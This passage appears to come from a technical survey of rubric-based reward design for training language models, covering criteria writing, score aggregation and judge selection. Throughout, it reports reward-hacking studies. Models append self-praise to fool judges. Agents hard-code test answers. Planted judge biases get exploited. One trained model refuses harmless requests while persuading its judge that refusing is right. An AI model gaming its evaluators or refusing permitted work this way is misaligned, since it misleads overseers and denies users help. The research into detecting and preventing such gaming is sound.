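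All of this evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the decline went away, and they ran each configuration only once. The result was milder on HealthBench, whose rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on absence criteria, but this doesn't establish the cause either, because the model had trained on the same lopsided rubrics in both cases. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes the problem to adding up criteria scores, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed critical one. I think the two explanations are compatible, since a rubric needs both criteria that penalise errors and a scoring rule that makes the penalty matter.

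### Rewriting weak criteria

Gunjal and colleagues recommend that rubrics draw on expert knowledge, cover common errors as well as good points, give more weight to what matters more, and use criteria that a judge can check without outside knowledge. On HealthBench, their model trained on AI-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the rubric writer had seen a reference answer and 32.0% when it hadn't. The model trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. A team with few experts may therefore do best to ask them for one good reference answer per question.

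*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives rubric writers more specific rules. Each criterion should test one idea and have a yes-or-no answer. For example, "Response is too verbose" becomes "Response is less than 500 words long". A criterion about naming a Nobel Prize winner should list the acceptable names.

Mahmoud and colleagues instruct the judge to accept any one item from a list that begins with "such as". If a criterion requires ways to save electricity "such as" lowering the thermostat, using LED bulbs and unplugging idle devices, an answer that mentions only LED bulbs fully meets it. If the rubric's author wants all three, the rubric needs three criteria.

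The pregnancy criterion shows how a rewrite works. Suppose it is worth 5 points. An author could replace it with these three:

- States explicitly that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass (3 points).
- States explicitly that this dilutes the blood (2 points).
- States that red cell mass falls in a normal pregnancy (−3 points).

The last one checks for a mistake that is easy to make because the concentration of red cells falls even though their total mass rises. The table compares the old criterion, scored by a lenient judge, with the new ones, scored by a judge that answers the narrower questions correctly.

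| What the answer says | Old criterion | New criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, which dilutes the blood | 5 | 5 |
| Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass | 5 | 3 |
| Blood volume rises in pregnancy | 5 | 0 |
| Red cell mass falls while plasma volume rises, which dilutes the blood | 5 | −1 |

Splitting a criterion has drawbacks. The judge has to give three verdicts instead of one, and the author has to divide the original points among the parts so that the topic doesn't gain weight. An answer can also earn points for half of an idea. That is fine here, but not for a criterion that asks for a drug and its safe dose, because naming the drug without the dose may be dangerous. Such a criterion should stay whole, with an instruction to check each part before giving a verdict.

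Another weak criterion from the same rubrics is "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action". For the person whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone, it rewards a stock sentence that is also poor advice, since they don't need to see a doctor before sitting up straight. A better version would give 3 points for naming weakness or numbness in an arm as a reason to see a doctor, and deduct 2 for telling the user to see one before trying a change of posture. A clinician should choose the warning signs, which is part of why specific criteria cost more to write than generic ones.

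### Adding absence criteria

A rubric can't consist only of absence criteria, because an empty answer contains no errors and would meet all of them. In training, if all 16 answers in a group avoid a fault, the criterion adds the same amount to every score and doesn't affect what the model learns. It has an effect only when some answers commit the fault, so a team shouldn't delete it just because every answer currently meets it.

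The broadest criteria are hard to judge. To decide whether an answer contains "no medically incorrect statements", a judge has to check every claim in it. A criterion that names one likely error, like the one about red cell mass, is much easier to judge, but whoever writes it has to anticipate the error. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives this writing effort as a reason to look for other remedies.

Some tricks are common enough that a team can write a criterion once and add it to every rubric. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe training Llama 4 Maverick at Meta to follow complicated instructions. The model began adding remarks like "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which sometimes misled the judge. The researchers added two criteria to each rubric. One requires "a clean response without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the other checks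 that the last sentence isn't cut off.

One example is a request for five number jokes for a kindergarten class. Without the two criteria, the model followed most of the jokes with a note on which requirements they met, then revised and reprinted the whole set several times. With the criteria, it wrote five jokes and stopped, though the jokes were no funnier.

He and colleagues report that the criteria fully solved the problem, but they support this with sample answers and give no figures. They had also trained a better judge, which reduced the same trick. The model's 6.7-point gain on their benchmark came from the whole method, so it is weak evidence about these two criteria. The scoring rule probably helped too, because an answer got no credit unless it met every criterion. In an ordinary weighted sum with 20 equal criteria, a boastful answer would lose only 5% of its score.

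Criteria work better when they are specific to the question. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list for all questions did worse than rubrics written for each one, because the fixed list missed what each question required.

### Revising criteria during training

A rubric's author can't anticipate every habit a model will pick up. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers both get full marks, though one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful, and the other adds that the resulting calcium carbonate dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but beside the point.

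Their method adds criteria as training proceeds. For each question, a program pairs eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version. The language model o3-mini looks in each pair for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs of gaming, and turns them into new criteria. After it merges duplicates, about eight remain, and the judge uses them alongside the original ones.

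Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for doing this. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that

error in a training step ≤ S × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where S depends on how strongly the model's answers respond to changes in its parameters. Adding a criterion that belongs in the rubric lowers this limit. The result doesn't cover criteria that don't belong there.

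They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In AlpacaEval, included in the table below, a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The length-controlled version adjusts for answer length.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate | GPQA-Diamond accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 34.7% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 36.2% |
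| Human-written rubrics plus a fixed general checklist | 44.4% | 30.3% | 36.6% |
| Human-written rubrics plus new criteria during training | 55.0% | 30.4% | 38.1% |

The new criteria raised the ordinary win rate by 8.6 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 2.4, about the same as the fixed checklist. Training on the human-written rubrics alone raised the ordinary rate by 16 points but did not raise the length-controlled rate. Most of the apparent improvement on AlpacaEval therefore seems to come from longer answers. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice exam, is more convincing but small.

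The method requires eight extra comparisons per question each time the question comes up in training. It also nearly doubles the judge's work on general questions, which started with about 10 criteria each. Someone should also read the new criteria. In one published example, a question about synthesising a cyclohexane compound has several new criteria about protecting human neurons. This may only be a mix-up in the figure, but if such criteria were used in training, the model would be rewarded for meeting them.

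Changing the rubric also makes scores from different weeks hard to compare, so a team needs a fixed rubric for measuring progress, like the one Rezaei and colleagues had. Shan and Shao warn that criteria can drift when a model and its rubric are repeatedly adjusted in response to each other. *MetaRubric* (2026) tries to limit this drift by revising criteria in response to the model's errors while preserving the original rubric's purpose.

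### Attacking the rubric before use

A team can also look for loopholes before training starts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate this search with several copies of one language model in different roles:

1. An attacker reads the rubric and writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task.
2. The usual judge checks that the answer really does get full marks.
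3. A quality judge, which can't see the rubric, checks that the flaw is real and serious.
4. A repairer revises the rubric. The program keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria have survived.

The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision. In a simple case, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name, so the repairer added a check on the location.

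Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, with one answer in each pair known to be better. Rubrics written directly by the model picked the better answer 70.1% of the time on average, and the repaired ones 77.1%. The best competing method, from *Chasing the Tail*, reached 74.0%. The repaired rubrics were hardly any longer, and on one benchmark the average number of criteria rose from 4.4 to 4.7.

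Writing out the bad answers was important. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws, without an answer to demonstrate them. Asking a model to criticise its own rubric is therefore a poor substitute for having an attacker write bad answers.

The benefits for training were less even. Across three small models and five measures, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 cases. The smallest model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing method. For the most capable of the three, the win rate with the repaired rubrics was 42.4%, barely above the 42.2% with a simple checklist method.

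The method takes several rounds of model calls for each question, but a team runs it only once, before training. Its larger weakness is that one model plays almost every role, so the attacker, the quality judge and the reviewer will probably all miss a flaw that the model can't detect. The tests are also indirect, because choosing between two existing answers is easier than withstanding a model that searches for loopholes.

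*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured loopholes more directly, using questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One asks for a single figure for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that no prevention trials existed. An attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no figure scored 36.

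Across 150 such questions, attackers beat or matched the honest answer with a false one on 8% to 26%, depending on which model had written the rubric. These rates are uncertain, because when Qin and colleagues changed only the setup of the model that checked for false claims, the rate ranged from 33% to 76% for the same 45 rubrics and attacks. Telling the rubric writer to guard against unsupported claims didn't stop all the attacks, but rubrics based on an explicit list of what the evidence did and didn't permit withstood all 45.

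Such a list has to rule out errors in both directions. An early version for a question about vitamin D and mortality penalised an unsupported "yes" but accepted an unsupported "no". The opposite mistake is to reward refusal on every question, so Qin and colleagues also included 48 questions that the evidence does answer. A team without an automated attacker can check for both kinds of error by writing, for a few dozen questions, the worst answer that would still get full marks and the best answer that would not.

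## Combining the criteria into one score

Two teams can use the same criteria and the same judge and still train very different models, because the aggregation rule determines how much each verdict counts. Four rules are common:

- A weighted sum adds up the points for every criterion that an answer meets.
- For an overall score, the judge reads the whole list and gives the answer a single rating, often from 1 to 10.
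- When criteria form groups, a group's points count only if the answer meets every criterion in it.
- A hard requirement sets the score to zero if the answer fails it, whatever else the answer contains.

Answers A and B from the first example tie under a weighted sum, even though B recommends the wrong action. Suppose the rubric's owner groups the recommendation with the sources (8 points), groups the alternatives with the caveat (5 points), and leaves structure on its own (2 points).

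| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 67% | 67% |
| Grouped criteria | 67% | 47% |
| Weighted sum, with the correct recommendation as a hard requirement | 67% | 0% |
| Every criterion required | 0% | 0% |

B now gets nothing for its sources, because they support a wrong recommendation. Criteria belong in the same group when one is worth little without the other. The choice of groups greatly affects the scores. If the owner had paired the recommendation with the alternatives and the sources with the caveat, A would have scored 13% and B 47%.

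A weighted sum gives partial credit and lets a team trace any change in the score to particular criteria. An overall score needs no hand-tuned weights and did best in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, though they still consider sums easier to interpret. However, it doesn't provide the separate verdicts needed to calculate an exploitation rate. Groups and hard requirements prevent strengths on minor criteria from making up for a serious failure, but they give up some partial credit.

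### Why a sum invites gaming

When the score is a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds that criterion's share of the total weight, however hard it is to meet. A correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care may add as many points as a reminder to drink water. Because the decision takes clinical reasoning and the reminder takes only a sentence, a model that often gets the decision wrong can raise its score more easily by adding reminders than by improving its decisions.

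Grouping changes the prices. Let pᵢ be the probability that an answer meets criterion i, and assume that these probabilities are independent. A small increase in pᵢ then raises the expected score at the following rate:

sum: wᵢ / W

group: (W_g / W) × (product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group)

Here W is the rubric's total weight and W_g is the group's weight. Meeting a grouped criterion raises the expected score by the group's share of the total weight, multiplied by the chance that the answer meets every other criterion in the group.

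Suppose a model gives the correct recommendation 30% of the time and cites sources 90% of the time. Under the sum, raising the rate of correct recommendations by one percentage point raises the expected score by 5/15 = 0.33 percentage points, and the same increase for sources raises it by 3/15 = 0.20. When the two criteria are grouped, the gains are 8/15 × 0.9 = 0.48 for the recommendation and 8/15 × 0.3 = 0.16 for the sources. Improving the recommendation now raises the score three times as much as improving the sources, compared with 1.7 times under the sum. The model can still easily earn points for the alternatives and the caveat, because they form a separate group.

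### The ProRubric experiments

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested these rules by training the same models on the same criteria and changing how the criteria were combined. Most of the results below are for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on medical questions with about 30 criteria each.

The researchers measured two scores on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the usual score, based on the criteria for each conversation. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, which the researchers kept out of training. These criteria check whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

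In the researchers' own method, ProRubric, a language model sorts the items in each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the answer fail the group regardless of what else it contains. The judge then gives one verdict per group.

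| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum with adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same wording, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same wording, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
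| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Results for trained models are averages over three runs. The weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. A team that looked only at the usual HealthBench score would have seen an improvement. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria. One of them requires that a referral not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. The ProRubric model met both criteria in 5,277 characters.

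Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered only 1.1 points. The training questions don't seem to be the cause either, because a model that learned by imitating strong answers from the same collection reached 66.3. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model brought appropriateness back to 49.3 but limited coverage to 28.4.

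The overall score may be the most useful result for a team with limited time. It needs no groups or rewriting, yet it matched ProRubric here, and with the 8-billion-parameter model it reached 47.6, compared with 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the sum. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group did about as well as the strict one, at 36.3. All of these variants stopped rewarding each criterion separately, and strictness doesn't seem to be what helped.

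### Changing the weights

Appropriateness still didn't improve when the researchers gave decisive criteria more weight. They tripled the weight of the criteria marked critical, which made up about 14% of all criteria, and removed the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria. If all the weights had started out equal, this would have raised the critical criteria's share of the total weight to about 38%.

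*Rubric Dropout* tested a different method, which gives more weight to the criteria whose verdicts vary most. On questions outside the training field, this did worse than leaving the weights alone, possibly because it concentrated the pressure on the criteria the model was learning to game. Leaving out a random 20% to 50% of the criteria during training worked at least as well as the ordinary sum. Leaving out 60% was too much because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality.

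A criterion's actual influence on the score can also differ from its assigned weight, especially when the judge reports a degree of confidence instead of yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the difference between the judge's average score for answers that meet it and for answers that don't. The criterion's actual influence is its weight times this gain. If the gain is 0.5 for the recommendation, because correctness is hard to check, and 0.9 for the sources, then weights of 5 and 3 become 2.5 and 2.7, and the sources matter slightly more than the recommendation.

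Rescaling the scores to equalise the gains made the rankings worse. In one test, the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale. This is partly because rescaling magnifies the noise in criteria that the judge can barely distinguish. They had more success limiting how far any one criterion can separate two answers.

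### What the reward pays for

A team can look for bad incentives before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recorded how each edit changed the score out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same wording, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
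| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A paraphrase shouldn't change the score, so differences of about one point mean little. With a summed score, an answer that dropped its key advice but named one more item would gain about 6 points. Grouping removed the reward for naming items, and the failure clauses penalized the unnecessary test.

But none of the rules heavily penalized deleting the key advice, so the way the criteria are combined is probably not the whole problem. The judge may have kept giving credit after the advice was deleted, an error that *MetaRubric* calls vacuous credit. In training, this error lets an answer that omits a required action score as well as or better than one that includes it.

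The researchers repeated the tests in three other fields. They had a judge score 200 answers per field on four general points: dealing with the main request first, suiting the user's situation, avoiding padding, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows how that score changed after training and how much each of two edits added to the weighted sum.

| Field | Change after training on the sum | Change after ProRubric | Paid for naming an item | Paid for adding unrequested substance |
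|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

In science, many criteria required derivations, so naming an item earned no credit. The model added real material, but more than the question needed. Grouping the criteria in their original wording or using an overall score recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Rewriting the criteria therefore helped more than it did in medicine.

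Writing improved even though the summed score rewarded extra material more in that field than in science or dialogue. A reward for adding material therefore does not by itself predict that answers will get worse. The researchers do not determine why. One possibility is that extra detail often improves a story but gets in the way of emergency instructions. The fields also had different kinds of rubrics, with about 7.5 criteria per question in science and 27 to 32 in the others, so the effect of the subject is hard to separate from that of the rubric.

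A sum still makes sense when the user wants an exhaustive list. On ResearchQA, which tests how fully answers cover the scholarly literature, the model trained on the sum scored 62.9 and the ProRubric model scored 61.1, though the gap varied a lot between runs.

### Missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the same kind of decline to rubrics that contain too few penalties for errors. An experiment by the ProRubric researchers helps compare the two explanations. They added one criterion to every rubric, for whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person asking.

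| Rule | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

The added criterion improved appropriateness under the sum by 8.2 points, about as much as grouping did, and the two changes together worked better than either alone. This criterion checks something very similar to what the physicians' criteria check, so adding most other missing criteria would probably help less. Even with the best combination, the model scored 10 points below its untrained version.

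Summing the scores lets a model neglect a decisive criterion that is already in the rubric and make up the points elsewhere. Adding an unnecessary test lost no points for a different reason, which is that no criterion forbade it. ProRubric addresses both problems because its failure clauses add prohibitions and change how the score is calculated. Without most of those clauses, appropriateness was 34.5, almost the same as with grouping alone.

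### Limits of the repair

The ProRubric model still scored 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness, and its answers were more than three times as long. The main reason is probably that ProRubric still adds the group scores together. In one example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorts 32 criteria into four groups, worth 59 points for recognising the emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for the examination and tests, and 20 for clear communication. An answer that fails to send the user for urgent care can still score 75%.

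The groups can also be too strict. An answer that tells the user to get urgent care loses all 59 points if it doesn't also mention avoiding food and drink. The 118 points depend partly on explaining how an injury in one part of the body can cause pain in another, which seems like a lot of weight for one detail of physiology.

Strict rules also give a weaker learning signal. If a model meets each of 30 criteria 90% of the time, independently, only 4% of its answers meet all of them. In a set of eight answers, there is a 71% chance that all eight would score zero, and the model would then learn nothing from them. When the researchers merged each checklist into a single group, every answer received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets.

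All the judges in these experiments were language models. The main one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 compared with 0.65 on a scale up to 1). The sum also lowered appropriateness under two other judges, but by 19 and 8 points instead of 28. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric model to the untrained one in about two-thirds of the pairs with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%. The evidence that a sum does harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that training with ProRubric makes a model a better medical assistant.

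### Credit that depends on another criterion

A group treats all its criteria alike, but criteria often depend on each other in only one direction. For example, a correct recommendation is still useful without sources, but sources are of little use unless the recommendation is correct.

In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a sum ignores this. False credit propagation occurs when a criterion adds points or a penalty even though the condition that makes it relevant doesn't hold. This can happen even when every verdict is correct, as with answer B, which does cite sources. Similarly, a deduction for leaving out medical disclaimers makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice.

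Their method, GEAR, first maps which criteria depend on which. It then reduces the credit for a criterion when its condition seems not to hold:

credit = judge's score × [q + (1 − q) × λ]

Here q is the estimated probability that the condition holds, and λ is the share of the credit that remains if it doesn't. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for a weak dependence, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion would no longer apply. If there are several conditions, the method multiplies their bracketed factors together.

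If the score for sources depends strongly on the recommendation, answer B keeps 0.6 of its 3 points for sources and scores 51%, while A stays at 67%. If the judge thinks the recommendation has an even chance of being right, the sources still earn 1.8 points.

They trained two models with each rule and averaged the scores over three benchmarks in medicine, writing and law.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
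|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit if the condition fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Reduced credit (GEAR) | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The strict rule did worse than the plain sum, probably because one wrong verdict could cancel points an answer had earned. On human-labelled cases where the condition held, the strict rule kept only 23% of the credit, compared with 65% for GEAR.

A simpler option is to write the condition into the criterion and keep the sum. "Cites sources" would become "Gives the correct recommendation and cites sources that support it". This raised the two models' average score from 66.5 to 70.2, about half of GEAR's improvement, so it's a good first step. These results are still mostly rubric scores. People preferred GEAR's answers in 73% of comparisons with a clear winner, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric and didn't check the facts as experts would.

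### Hard requirements

A model can't make up for breaking a hard requirement by earning points on other criteria. *Bank-World* (2026) uses hard requirements to evaluate AI agents on banking tasks, and *CARE* (2026) uses them in training to forbid known ways of gaming the reward.

Hard requirements are also useful when an agent could earn points by doing nothing. *Anchor* (2026) includes tasks in which an agent must repair a broken plan with as few changes as possible. An agent that leaves the plan alone makes no changes, so without a hard requirement it would earn partial credit for a plan that is still broken.

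*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a one-sided check for image models. If the check detects a known exploit, the image loses any positive reward for matching people's preferences. An image without the exploit gains nothing extra, so the check doesn't create a new way to earn points.

The evidence is mixed on whether to reward only answers that meet every criterion. He et al. found that this strict reward led to a score of 58.1 on their instruction-following benchmark, compared with 53.6 for rewarding the fraction of criteria met. However, the benchmark also counts only answers that meet every criterion, so the strict reward matched the test. The fractional reward did better in one of the three categories, which tests instructions from earlier in a conversation. An equal mix of the two rewards reportedly scored 55.7, although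 its three category scores average only 52.8.

Strict rules probably suit explicit instructions better than medical or legal advice. Someone who asks for five jokes in a certain format can reasonably want every requirement met, and a judge can check them fairly easily.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a compromise for questions about images. They divide criteria into essential and additional, and allow partial credit. An answer scores zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. An answer that only partly meets one essential criterion still receives its weighted sum. Their models improved, but the method included several other changes, so the results are weak evidence for this scoring rule.

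Each hard requirement also makes the score more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge is right 95% of the time on each of five hard requirements, and its errors are independent, it will give a zero to 23% of the answers that meet all five. A rubric should therefore have very few hard requirements, and its owner should check that the judge almost never gets them wrong.

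## Choosing the judge and testing it

A scoring rule works as intended only if the judge gives credit for meeting the criteria and for nothing else. In practice, judges also reward features that no criterion mentions, and a model in training learns to supply them. Some answers end with self-praise or a claim to meet every requirement, as Llama 4 Maverick's did in the work by He and colleagues. Others repeat certain words or follow the same template whether or not it suits the question.

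Suppose a programming task asks for a function that sorts lists, and the tests try it on three lists. A program that recognises those three lists and returns stored answers passes every test without sorting anything. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave AI agents programming problems in which this kind of cheating was easy. A language model judge was highly effective at spotting the clear cases, and adding tests the agents hadn't seen improved detection only minimally.

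### How a small preference becomes a habit

Nobody has to tell the model what the judge likes. Training compares each answer's score with its group's average, and a common method, group relative policy optimization, also divides the difference by the spread of the scores:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose eight answers are equally good and the judge gives seven of them 0.70. The eighth ends with a line of self-praise, which raises its score to 0.72. Its advantage is about 2.6. If self-praise raised the score ten times as much, to 0.90, the advantage would still be about 2.6, because the standard deviation would also be ten times as large.

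When answers otherwise tie, even a tiny preference of the judge's decides what the model learns. Zhang and colleagues found that strong answers often do tie on a rubric. When the answers differ in quality, the same preference accounts for less of the spread in scores and takes longer to have an effect.

### An experiment with planted preferences

In an ordinary training run it's hard to say when gaming began, because nobody can observe true quality and the judge has several preferences at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting one known preference at a time. Their training environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer against the rubric, which gives a clean score, and the other only checks for the planted feature. The model's reward is

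reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

This is a large bonus, since the researchers counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, VerInstruct (which tests instruction following) and HealthBench. In separate runs, they planted a preference for certain words, a warm or well-wishing tone, self-praise, or a three-part format.

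The researchers dated the start of gaming to the first step at which the average bonus passed a threshold and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. At the lowest thresholds, about 16% of all answers were earning the bonus and 15% of the top-scoring ones showed the feature. The researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

| Dataset | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Gaming began at step | Detector's estimate |
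|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | – | never | – |
| HealthBench | Three-part format | – | never | – |

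In the six runs with gaming, the reward kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. A team that tested a judge in a 200-step pilot would have noticed nothing wrong in three of those runs.

Self-praise did the most damage. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, the model trained on the clean score alone 47.4, and the model trained with the self-praise bonus 36.1. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, the corresponding scores for the VerInstruct models were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising VerInstruct model scored 10.5 and the cleanly trained one 8.5, so anyone relying on that benchmark would have chosen the wrong model.

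The clean score has a weakness of its own, because it also comes from a language model with preferences that nobody planted or measured.

### Why models find some preferences sooner

Wang and colleagues explain the different starting points with an odds ratio, which measures whether a feature tends to accompany good answers before any gaming has begun. They calculated it from the first 60 steps:

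odds ratio = (odds that a successful answer has the feature) / (odds that an unsuccessful answer has it)

If 20 of 100 successful answers contain self-praise, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 32 of 100 unsuccessful answers contain it, the odds are 32 to 68, or 0.47. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.53, the figure for self-praise on VerInstruct.

With a ratio above 1, training the model to answer well also makes the feature more common, because the algorithm reinforces everything in a successful answer. The model then produces the feature often enough for the bonus to have an effect. With a ratio well below 1, learning to answer well makes the feature rarer, and the bonus has to overcome that first. Within each dataset, a higher ratio always went with an earlier start. The pattern doesn't fully hold across the two datasets, since the run with the highest ratio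 (1.09) had only the third-earliest start. Six runs of one small model are weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. It suggests that a judge's bias toward friendly endings will cause trouble before its bias toward boasts does.

The researchers suspect that the two planted features the model never learned were too rare in those datasets for it to discover in time.

Once a habit starts, how fast it spreads seems to depend on how hard the feature is to write. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the words 100% of the time, the tone 99% and the self-praise 95%, but the format only 66%. The format was also the only habit that spread slowly. Its share of the high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 made no real difference to that pace, though a larger bonus made the habit start earlier.

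### Finding the start in the training logs

Most teams have no clean score to compare with the reward, so Wang and colleagues built a language model agent that detects gaming from ordinary logs. The agent is given the step number, question, answer, rubric and total score. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes what has changed, writes small programs to count the suspected feature, and narrows down the step at which the feature began to increase sharply.

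The better of two versions found gaming in all six runs, and its estimates of when the gaming started were off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the format run, where the habit grew so gradually that the choice of threshold alone moves the start from step 301 to step 443. General coding agents with the same logs also noticed the gaming but dated it less accurately. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 steps and judged each step separately, missed the gaming in half the runs. One answer with a boastful ending looks unremarkable, and the pattern is visible only when someone compares answers from different stages of training.

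All six runs contained gaming, so this comparison cannot measure the false alarm rate. Each run also had only one planted preference, while real judges have many.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge can give its verdict immediately or write out its reasoning first. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the two as training signals in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges and had the reference judge score the models' answers.

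| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, not taught by the reference judge | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, taught by the reference judge | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, taught by the reference judge | 89.3 | kept rising |

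Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, multiplied by 100. Higher agreement didn't predict less gaming in training. The judge with the highest agreement allowed severe gaming, while a much smaller one with lower agreement did not appear to. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the gaming. Judges seemed to work better when they learned from the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and when they reasoned at length. The best judge wrote about 980 tokens per verdict, and versions that wrote 200 or 43 produced weaker models.

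However, the models with the best scores hadn't become more helpful. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from one of them and found the same pattern throughout. The model had learned to decline harmless requests and add text to persuade the judge that declining was correct. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions several times to rule this out, but the reference judge was still fooled. GPT-4.1, the judge on Arena-Hard, was fooled too, and this 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6% there in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

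A reasoning judge is probably still the better choice, since the non-reasoning judges failed sooner and more obviously. But the smaller judges had learned from the reference judge, so they probably missed the same problems it did, which made it poorly suited to catching their mistakes. OpenAI made both the reference judge and GPT-4.1, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge from another developer would have noticed those mistakes.

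### Models that reason about the judge

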